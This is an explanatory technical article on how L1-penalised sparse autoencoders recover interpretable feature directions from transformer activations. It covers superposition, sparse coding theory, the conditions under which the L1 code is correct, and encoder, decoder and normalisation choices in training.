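# How L1-penalised sparse autoencoders find interpretable directions in transformer activations

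## Why single neurons are hard to read, and what superposition proposes

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to break down the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a list of numbers from inside a language model and learns to rebuild it using only a few of its thousands of elements at a time. Researchers hope each element will stand for something a person can name. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic trained such autoencoders on the activations of a very small language model. To keep few elements active, they used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the elements' activations, and they found elements that respond to Arabic script or to DNA sequences. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior through its parts. Researchers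 developed it because single neurons, the most obvious parts to study, are hard to interpret.

### Tokens, layers and activation vectors

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or half of an Arabic character. For each token, the transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which its layers read from and add to. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own weights, sums the products and adds a constant. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the neuron then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. A second set of weights converts the neurons' outputs into a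 vector that is added to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit gives a token a higher probability.

At each of these stages, the current token in its context has a list of numbers called the activation vector, x. In Bricken and colleagues' model, the MLP layer has 512 neurons, so x has 512 numbers. The word "left" produces a different list in "she left the room" than in "the left hand".

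Such a list would be easy to read if every position had its own meaning. *Representational Capacity* (2026) gives the idealised case of a three-entry vector in which [1, 0, 0] stands for "Cat". But one neuron in the 512-neuron layer responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responded to a single concept would be monosemantic. Image networks also have polysemantic neurons, such as one in the classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. An observer who sees that such a neuron is active cannot tell from this which of its triggers is present, and its outgoing weights mix the effects of all of them. Researchers still disagree about how far this rules out neurons as the unit of analysis.

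### Features as directions

The alternative is to look for meaning in combinations of neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, such as the text being in Korean. (Many papers also use "feature" for the hidden elements of the autoencoder, which are called "units" here to avoid confusion.) Features are hard to define exactly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that seemed too broad. They also considered including only properties that humans understand, but that would exclude any that a model discovered before people did. They settled on a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

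The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. A direction is a list of numbers, one per dimension, scaled to length one. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths f₁ and f₂, the activation vector is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are their directions. In the special case where one neuron stands for one concept, the direction has a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, older models that give each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Another argument for the hypothesis is that most of a transformer's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. The hypothesis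 concerns only how the model stores a feature, such as whether a text is Korean, and the computation that detects the feature may be complicated.

The hypothesis that all features are linear is probably wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which single directions predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and in which pushing activations along those directions changes the model's behaviour. It concludes that the hypothesis is "almost certainly false" for transformers, but that some features are close enough to directions for the approximation to be useful. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the definitions have also changed from paper to paper, and recommends that any claim of linearity specify the model, the location in it, the feature and the texts.

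Even if features are directions, they need not line up with neurons. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect them to, because rotating the whole stream and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would change the numbers in every position without changing what the model computes. In the MLP layer, however, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align features with neurons. Polysemantic neurons in that layer therefore need an explanation.

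### Three directions in two dimensions

Superposition is the leading candidate explanation for why single neurons are hard to read. Under this hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Because there are fewer neurons than features, some neurons must help represent several features.

A simple example has three features and two dimensions. The feature directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) are 120 degrees apart and point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. We read a feature by multiplying the activation vector by the feature's direction entry by entry and adding up the products. Because the directions overlap, each active feature changes the readings of the other two. Researchers call this interference. If the directions were perpendicular, every absent feature would have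 a reading of zero.

| Features active at strength 1 | Activation vector | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. With two active, both readings come out at half their proper strength, and with all three active, the vector is zero. How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each is active on half of all tokens, independently of the others, then whenever one is active there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the others is too. If each is active on one token in a hundred, that chance falls to about 2 per cent, so the layer can represent a third feature with only rare errors.

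More crowded arrangements also need a small negative constant added before the ReLU. Five directions in a plane, for example, form a pentagon in which neighbouring directions overlap by about +0.31, which ReLU alone would let through. The constant removes this overlap but also lowers the true reading somewhat. In higher dimensions, the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but how many a layer can use still depends on sparsity. If a small, fixed number of features is active at a time, results from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) allow exponentially many features, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) reaches a similar result for features that weighted sums can read out. Elhage and colleagues calculated that if a fixed share of all features is active instead,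 the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

### What the toy models established

Superposition is geometrically possible. Elhage and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would produce it. They generated artificial inputs in which every entry was a feature, equal to zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Their model multiplied each input by a matrix W to compress it into fewer dimensions, multiplied the result by the transpose of W to expand it again, then added a constant and applied a ReLU. They trained the model to minimise the squared error between input and output, weighting each feature's error by an importance they had assigned to it.

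With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on S. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Storing a feature reduces the error from leaving it out, but overlaps between stored features add error. Without the ReLU, this added error always outweighs the gain from storing more features than there are dimensions. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add no error when only one feature is active, and as S rises, inputs with one active feature account for nearly all of the error on inputs with any active features.

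In a further experiment, the network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were common, each neuron responded to only one. As features became rarer, polysemantic neurons appeared alongside the monosemantic ones and eventually replaced them. Researchers see a similar mixture in real networks. Teams at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the basic results.

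These were toy models, trained on data that the researchers had built from sparse, independent features. They show that training can lead to superposition under those conditions, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports supporting evidence that open-weight models fit a scaling law that theory predicts for networks in strong superposition. The same survey finds that researchers cannot tell from activations alone whether a layer holds more features than dimensions, because the answer depends on which features they list, how much error they tolerate and how they decode the features. *Representational Capacity* treats the millions of directions that autoencoders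 extracted from the model Claude 3 Sonnet as direct evidence of superposition, but that argument is weaker than it looks because the experimenter decides how many directions an autoencoder has.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons remained polysemantic. They explain this with an example of four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Where feature directions do overlap, the overlap may be more than noise. *Semantic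 Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that related features lie at meaningful angles to one another.

### From superposition to a search

If the hypothesis holds, it suggests a way to find the features. Every activation vector would be approximately a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

with a constant vector b, far more directions than x has entries, and nearly all the strengths equal to zero for any given token. The directions together form a dictionary, which is overcomplete when it has more members than there are dimensions. Nobody knows the directions or the strengths in advance. But a search for a dictionary that rebuilds many activation vectors, each from a few members, might recover the directions that the model uses.

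Inferring which directions make up a vector depends on sparsity. In the triangle above, the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of each to any sum leaves the result unchanged. The vector (1, 0) is therefore both d₁ and 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃, and only the requirement to use few directions selects the first. Using a single dictionary for all inputs adds a second constraint, because a direction that fits only one vector wastes a place in the dictionary.

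This remains a conjecture about trained models, and it could be false even where the reconstruction is good. The features may not be linear or sparse, or the search may find directions that summarise the training text efficiently and play no part in the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

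### Where the method came from

The search is older than transformers. Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) described small patches of nature photographs as sums of learned patterns, with a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. One penalty they tried was L1, the sum of absolute values. The learned patterns were short, oriented edges, much like the stimuli that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. When the algorithm was given artificial images made from known components, it recovered those components. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined the case where there are more patterns than input dimensions.

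Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) later applied an L1 penalty to word embeddings in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, turning vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, about 91 per cent of them zeros. They then asked people to pick out the intruder from five words, four of which scored high on the same dimension. Across the four kinds of embedding they tested, people succeeded 57 per cent of the time with the original dimensions and 71 per cent with the sparse ones. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of vectors for the garment, the drawn match and the act of tying. They could approximately recover such senses using about 2,000 directions shared across words, with at most five directions per word.

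Yun, Chen and colleagues (*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, 2021) moved from fixed word vectors to the activations of BERT, an early transformer. One of their directions responded to "left" when it meant "departed". The direction's strength in the fourth layer was enough to tell the verb from other uses about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

After the toy models appeared, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the simplest tool available, an autoencoder with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty. Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) describes a test on artificial data with twice as many true directions as dimensions. The autoencoder recovered the true directions when the penalty was neither too strong nor too weak, which slightly surprised them. The results on a small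 language model looked different enough that they left open whether the autoencoder had recovered true directions there too.

Two groups applied sparse autoencoders to language models in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small public models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Bricken and colleagues chose the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors and concentrated on one dictionary of 4,096. Each direction's effect on the logits is easy to inspect in a one-layer model because it is nearly a plain sum. They acknowledged that linear features are also more likely in such a simple model than in deeper ones, and cited the work on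 multilayer transformers as partial evidence that deeper models have them too.

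## How an L1 penalty selects a few directions

Learning a dictionary requires finding the directions and deciding, for each activation vector, which directions to use and how strongly. The second task is easier to follow on its own, so suppose for now that the dictionary is known. The strengths for one activation vector x form its code, f, and each entry f_i is the activation of one unit. Sparse coding means finding a code that reconstructs x accurately while leaving most units at zero.

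Accuracy alone does not determine the code, as the triangle of directions showed. With the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, an exact reconstruction must satisfy 512 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that infinitely many codes can then produce the same vector, so we need another rule to choose among them.

### Counting the active units or adding them up

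Minimising L0, the number of active units, is the most direct way to select a few directions, but it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. With 4,096 directions, there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose just ten. L0 also doesn't show gradual methods which small changes help, because lowering an activation from 0.9 to 0.1 leaves the count unchanged. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, add that L0 is poorly suited to noisy data, since a vector that is the sum of a few directions plus a little noise may have no exact sparse code.

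The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the activations. The best code is then the one with the lowest value of

squared reconstruction error + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The activations come out of a ReLU and are never negative, so there is no need for absolute values. For a fixed dictionary, this problem (statisticians call it the LASSO) is convex, so it has no local minima that are worse than the best one, and standard algorithms solve it. The directions must have a fixed length, normally one. Otherwise, doubling every direction and halving every activation would give the same reconstruction at half the penalty.

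Penalising the sum of the activations can make some of them exactly zero. For a single unit, let a be the component, along the unit's direction, of whatever the other units have left unexplained. Setting the unit's activation to f leaves an error of (a − f)² along that direction and adds λf to the penalty. The total is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative, so the unit stays off until a exceeds λ/2. A penalty on the squared activation, λf², gives f = a/(1 + λ) instead, which is zero only if a is zero. The squared penalty is so small for small activations that the code fills up with them, whereas the L1 penalty rises at the same rate however small the activation is. L1 also lowers the activation of units that should be on by λ/2, a distortion known as shrinkage.

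### Choosing a code

In the triangle example, suppose that features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, so that x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). Because the three directions add up to zero, every code (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t ≥ 0 reconstructs x exactly. The L1 cost of these codes is 2 + 3t, which is lowest at t = 0, so the penalty selects (1, 1, 0), which has two active units. Training minimises the reconstruction error and the penalty together, which makes the activations slightly too low. With λ = 0.1, the best code is (0.9, 0.9, 0), in which the correct units are still active.

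The result depends on activations being non-negative. Since x also equals −d₃, a code that allowed negative activations could be (0, 0, −1), with an L1 norm of only 1. That code would represent the presence of features 1 and 2 as a negative amount of feature 3.

A squared penalty would also have given t = 0 here. The two penalties give different results if we add a fourth direction, d₄ = (0.5, 0.87), which points exactly along x. All four codes below rebuild x without error.

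| Code for d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄ | Active units (L0) | Sum (L1) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0) | 3 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.67) | 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

L0 and L1 both select d₄ alone. The squared penalty selects the last code, which spreads the vector over three units, because several moderate activations have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. If x came from two separate features that happened to occur together, d₄ would be the wrong answer, because the penalty would have merged them into one unit.

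### Turning the directions towards the data

So far the dictionary has been fixed, but in training its directions can move. The penalty influences where they end up, even though it contains only activations. Suppose all the data lie along two perpendicular axes, so that each point has one active feature. Let the dictionary be two perpendicular directions, rotated by θ from the axes, and allow negative activations to keep the example simple. The point (1, 0) then has the code (cos θ, −sin θ). The reconstruction is perfect at every angle, so the error again gives no basis for choosing one.

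The L1 penalty for the point is cos θ + sin θ, which is 1 when the dictionary lines up with the data, 1.37 at 30 degrees and 1.41 at 45 degrees. The sum of squares, cos² θ + sin² θ, is 1 at every angle, so of the two penalties only L1 turns the dictionary towards the axes. Its effect is also strong for small errors, since a rotation of one degree raises the penalty by about 1.7 per cent.

The L1 penalty turns the dictionary toward the feature directions because the data is sparse. If the points were spread evenly around a circle, the average penalty would be about 1.27 at every angle of the dictionary, so it would have no effect on the rotation. If the two features always occurred together and were equally strong, all the points would lie on the diagonals, and the penalty would turn the dictionary to the diagonals.

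Gribonval and Schnass tried the same thing with less tidy data, generating 1,000 points from two nearly perpendicular directions. About half of the points used both directions. They computed the L1 penalty for every possible pair of angles and found minima only at the true pair of directions, in either order. In repeated trials with other settings, errors were rare when the overlap between the directions was smaller than the share of coefficients that were zero, though this rule held best for very sparse data. These dictionaries had as many directions as dimensions. Overcomplete dictionaries, which have more directions than dimensions, are harder to analyse. When the directions are learned too, the problem is no longer convex, so different training runs may end in different minima.

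When activations cannot be negative, a direction can represent only one arm of each axis. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, trained a dictionary of 30 directions on cross-shaped data, and only four units ever became active, one for each arm.

### Why the directions differ from one another

The L1 penalty does not explain why the other 26 units did not become copies of the four. If a feature has strength 1, the penalty is the same whether one unit has an activation of 1 or two identical units each have an activation of 0.5. L0, which counts active units, is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, and *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ¹/ℓ⁰-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019) notes that the sparsest code would never use both copies. A squared penalty would be lower with two copies, since 0.25 + 0.25 is less than 1.

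Duplicate units are wasteful because they remove no further reconstruction error. Suppose there are three perpendicular features and three units, with λ = 0.1. Two units are copies that share feature 1, the third represents feature 2, and none represents feature 3. When feature 3 is active alone at strength 1, the loss is 1, all of it reconstruction error. If one of the copies is turned to feature 3, its best activation on those tokens is 0.95, and the loss there falls to 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.10. The loss on tokens with feature 1 does not change, because the remaining copy can supply the combined activation of both. As long as the dictionary represents something in the data badly, a duplicate is more useful representing that instead.

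Dorrell's analysis shows that, in the notation used here, another unit can reduce the loss only if the dictionary leaves some activation vector with an error longer than λ/2, the same threshold a single unit must pass to switch on. On the cross, four units are enough to bring every error down to that length. Dorrell also showed that if two units have similar but not identical directions and are never off at the same time, the best dictionary does not contain both, because they explain much the same data and merging them adds little error.

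Real autoencoders seem to satisfy such conditions on text like their training data. Dorrell checked an autoencoder trained on a middle layer of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of units on the training text, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

Near-copies do occur in practice, at least with other training methods. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined TopK autoencoders, which drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest activations. In a dictionary for Pythia-70M, the two most similar directions had an overlap of 0.99. In a much larger dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, the highest overlap was 1.00, and at least 80 per cent of the units were never active. The argument against duplicates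 applies to the best dictionary, which training may not find.

### When the L1 code is the right one

The triangle was small enough to check by hand. For larger dictionaries, mathematicians have worked out conditions under which the L1 code has exactly the right units active, assuming that the dictionary is known and that x is a sum of a few of its directions.

The simplest condition uses coherence, μ, which is the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, ignoring its sign. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives the theorem, which two groups proved independently in 2003. If an exact code has fewer than

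½(1 + 1/μ)

active units, it is the only code that minimises L0 and also the only one that minimises L1. The hard problem and the easy one then have the same answer. In the triangle, μ is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, so the theorem covers codes with a single active unit. Since it allows negative activations, the code it guarantees for x = d₁ + d₂ is (0, 0, −1). With a coherence of 0.1, it would cover codes with up to five active units.

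An overcomplete dictionary cannot have a coherence of zero. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes the Welch bounds, which limit how far apart a given number of directions can be. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the bounds imply a coherence of at least 0.041, so the guarantee would cover at most 12 active units even for an ideal dictionary of that size. The Pythia-70M dictionaries that Chaudhry and colleagues trained are this size. Their two closest directions have an overlap of 0.99, so the guarantee covers only one active unit, but the autoencoders used 16 or more per token.

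L1 may still work on such dictionaries, because coherence is a worst-case measure. One pair of near-copies makes it high for the whole dictionary, even for inputs that activate neither. A less strict condition, the restricted isometry property, requires every combination of a few directions to have nearly the length it would have if those directions were perpendicular. Two different sparse codes then cannot produce the same vector. Random directions have this property with high probability. Many language models have several thousand dimensions, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that about 920 would be enough, ignoring constant factors, for a million features of which 100 are active at a time.

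Random directions are an optimistic comparison, however. In compressed sensing, engineers choose the matrix, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) has two chapters on designing one with random numbers. Nobody designs the directions in a language model, and those for related features may well lie close together.

### The objection from correlated directions

A third condition, irrepresentability, describes more precisely how closeness between directions can make the L1 code use the wrong units. At the best L1 code, the penalty leaves a small part of x unexplained. Each active unit's direction has a dot product of exactly λ/2 with this remainder, because a slight increase in the unit's activation would raise the penalty as much as it lowered the reconstruction error. An inactive unit stays off only if its direction's dot product with the remainder is no higher than λ/2. Irrepresentability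 requires it to be strictly lower for every inactive unit.

In the triangle, with units 1 and 2 active, the remainder is λ(d₁ + d₂). The readings of d₁ and d₂ are λ/2, as the condition requires, and that of d₃ is −λ, so unit 3 stays off. The extra direction d₄ has a reading of λ, which exceeds λ/2 and breaks the condition, so the penalty replaces units 1 and 2 with unit 4. An inactive direction is therefore most likely to displace active ones when it lies between several of them, even if it is not especially close to any.

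An overcomplete dictionary doesn't violate this condition on every input, although Chaudhry and colleagues state that dictionaries for language models "necessarily" violate it because they are overcomplete. If only one unit should be active, the condition holds for any dictionary without exact copies. With non-negative activations, it also held for two units in the triangle, which is overcomplete. A violation becomes more likely as more units are active and as their directions overlap more with others. The researchers' test with artificial data is consistent with this. All the methods they tried worked reasonably well when the true directions were unrelated, but the standard methods became unstable when each direction contained a large shared component.

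In practice, overlap matters only among directions that are active together on real inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore relaxes the restricted isometry property to cover only sets of units that are active together. The paper's overlap score is zero if all the directions in such a set are perpendicular. A TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, with 40 active units per token, scored 0.18. Allowing negative activations and adding a training term that discourages overlap lowered the score to 0.11. A TopK dictionary trained on artificial data with random true directions scored 0.10. The directions in the language model's dictionary thus overlap more than random ones would, though not severely.

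*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares standard and TopK autoencoders with one that picks its directions one at a time, each chosen to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. On very small language models, the standard and TopK dictionaries had less overlap overall than the sequential one, but the directions they activated together were often more correlated. The recovery conditions require low overlap between directions that are active together.

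*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports, by contrast, that its learned dictionary satisfies the assumptions of low coherence and sparsity. This test is weak because the coherence only has to be below 1, which is true of any dictionary without exact copies, and the limit on the number of active units contains an unspecified constant.

These conditions take the dictionary as given, but an autoencoder has to learn it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data to separate the difficulty of learning the dictionary from that of finding the sparse code. An algorithm that solved the L1 problem separately for each input recovered the active features almost perfectly using the true directions, but not using the directions an autoencoder had learned, because many of those were substantially wrong. Even with a correct dictionary, a smaller difficulty would remain,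 because an autoencoder computes its code in a single step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder cannot always reach the best sparse code, even where compressed sensing shows that the code is recoverable.

### Measuring sparsity in language models

The recovery conditions are of little use if activation vectors are not sparse sums. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty will produce a sparse code for almost any data, with some loss of accuracy, so finding such a code is weak evidence that the data are sparse sums. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a measurement that would distinguish sparse sums from other data.

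The first measure tried, the number of nonzero entries in the code, overestimated the true number of active features on artificial data. Two other measures worked better. One is the sum of the activations divided by the largest, so three equal activations count as 3, while activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 count as 2. The other, the normalised loss, also includes the reconstruction error, so a code that leaves out much of the vector cannot score well. On artificial sparse sums, both measures came close to the true number of active features up to about 20 and levelled off above that. Both also separated three sparse datasets from three that were not sparse sums.

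Deng and colleagues then applied the normalised loss to the token embeddings of several small models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. These embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, all scored far lower than random Gaussian vectors, which have no preferred directions. The estimated number of active features rose with embedding size, but more slowly. In four BERT models, they also measured every later layer. The embeddings were the sparsest, and sparsity fell in the middle layers before rising again in the last ones. This may be because the middle layers represent many properties of the text at once, while the last layers keep only the information needed for prediction.

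These results are good evidence that the activations have structure that a sparse sum captures and a Gaussian lacks, but weaker evidence that this structure consists of sparse features. The count of active features assumes that the activations are sparse sums, and other kinds of data not among the controls might also score low. The test can also miss sparse features, because even perfectly sparse sums begin to look Gaussian when a layer has very many features in superposition.

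In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assumed that activation vectors are exact sparse sums over a well-behaved dictionary and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They proved that any smaller dictionary that also fits exactly must then use at least twice as many directions on some input. In their example, someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement could save space by using a single word for the pair, but would then need that word plus another meaning "without the pavement" to describe a tree in a field. Sparse descriptions are therefore hard to replace with different ones that work equally well.

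A related theorem implies that dictionaries trained on different texts should share directions for the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched across pairs of datasets. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent. The theory does not predict the percentage of matches, so a large unmatched share is compatible with it, but that share is also compatible with only part of the layer's activity being sparse.

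That weaker possibility fits doubts that all features are linear. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites an artificial recurrent network with "onion-like" features that do not correspond to directions. If language models also have such features, an L1 penalty could still find the sparse, linear features, but the dictionary would also contain directions that only approximate the rest.

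## How the autoencoder is built and trained

A sparse autoencoder uses a single hidden layer to learn the dictionary and compute a code for each activation vector. The encoder computes the code, the decoder rebuilds the vector from it, and the two are trained together.

### The forward pass and the loss

The autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues has an encoder matrix W_e, with one row per unit, and a decoder matrix W_d, whose columns are the directions. It also has two biases, which are vectors of learned constants. The encoder bias b_e has one entry per unit, and the decoder bias b_d has one entry per dimension of the activation vector. The code and the reconstruction x̂ are

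f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and the loss for one vector with n entries is

(1/n)‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared errors. Training minimises the average of this loss over many vectors.

The table shows how an autoencoder with two dimensions and three units processes the vector x = (2, 1.1). The autoencoder uses the three directions from the triangle, and each encoder row equals the matching direction. Every entry of b_e is −0.1, and b_d is (1, 1).

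| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract the decoder bias | (1, 0.1) |
| Multiply by the encoder matrix | 1, −0.41, −0.59 |
| Add the encoder bias | 0.9, −0.51, −0.69 |
| Apply ReLU to get the code | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| Multiply by the decoder matrix | (0.9, 0) |
| Add the decoder bias back | (1.9, 1) |

Both entries of the reconstruction are 0.1 too low, so the mean squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.09 and the loss is 0.10. For this vector, no other code has a lower loss.

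The error is a mean over the entries of the vector, but the penalty is a sum over the units, so the effect of a given λ depends on the number of entries. With 512 entries, the penalty lowers the activation of a unit that is active alone by 256λ, compared with λ/2 if the error were summed. The scale of the activations matters too, because doubling every vector quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty. Values of λ from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

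Subtracting b_d before the encoder affects training, although it doesn't let the network compute anything new, since a different encoder bias would have the same effect. On toy problems, Bricken and colleagues found that the autoencoder failed unless it had a learned bias at both its input and its output. They initialised b_d to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

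Training then adjusts the weights using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. In the example, units 2 and 3 are off, so this vector contributes nothing to the gradient of their weights. A unit that is off for every vector stops learning. Bricken and colleagues reset these dead units several times early in training.

### Keeping the directions at length one

Longer directions would let the autoencoder evade the penalty with smaller activations, so Bricken and colleagues hold every decoder column at length one. At first they simply rescaled the columns after each training step. This interfered with Adam, the optimiser they used, which bases its steps on running averages of past gradients. Part of each gradient pointed along the column and would only have changed its length. Rescaling undid that part of the step, but it stayed in Adam's averages. They got a small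 but real reduction in the loss by removing it beforehand, replacing the gradient g for a direction d with

g − (g·d)d

where g·d is the dot product. If d is (1, 0) and g is (−0.3, 0.4), the corrected gradient is (0, 0.4), which turns the direction without stretching it.

The columns still need rescaling afterwards, because even a step at right angles to a vector makes it slightly longer. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom Bricken and colleagues invited to comment on their work, accidentally left out this rescaling when replicating it. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that the column lengths came to carry some real information, which may have affected other results.

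Anthropic later dropped the constraint and changed the penalty instead. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following penalty to train autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet:

λ(f₁‖w₁‖ + f₂‖w₂‖ + f₃‖w₃‖ + …)

Here ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of unit i's decoder column. Doubling a column and halving its unit's activation leaves the product unchanged, so lengthening columns does not lower the penalty. After training, one can rescale every column to length one and treat the product as the unit's activation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) calls this penalty the most important change to the recipe since the work on the one-layer model. With large dictionaries, the older recipe had often led to higher losses, many dead units or many nearly identical ones. The update also changed several other settings without testing each one separately, so it is unclear how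 much of the improvement came from the penalty.

### Detecting a feature and rebuilding it

In the small example, each encoder row was a copy of the unit's direction. Cunningham and colleagues built this into their autoencoders by using one matrix for both the encoder and the decoder, which is known as tying the weights. They expected the direction used to detect a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it. Tying also halves the memory the autoencoder needs and leaves only one vector per unit to interpret as its direction.

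Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder matrices separate. Their reason is clearest when two features' directions overlap heavily, as with d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6). With tied weights, unit 1's reading is 0.8 when only feature 2 is present. A bias of −0.8 would remove this false reading, but it would also cut the unit's reading for its own feature from 1 to 0.2. With separate weights, the encoder rows can be (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67). Each unit then has a reading of 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other, while the decoder still adds the correct directions.

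The encoder row is the best direction for detecting a feature amid interference from others, and the decoder column is what the feature contributes to the activation vector. The two point the same way if all the feature directions are perpendicular, which is impossible when there are more directions than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues saw this difference in three units that respond to different kinds of base64 text (binary data written as letters, digits and a few symbols). The units' decoder columns pointed in similar directions, while their encoder rows were further apart.

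Nanda measured the cosine between each unit's encoder row and decoder column in an autoencoder with 16,384 units, trained on the 2,048 MLP neurons of another one-layer model. Excluding units that were almost never active, the median was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, compared with a cosine of 0.6 in the example above. A smaller group of units had cosines near 0.75. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the two vectors are clearly related but far from identical.

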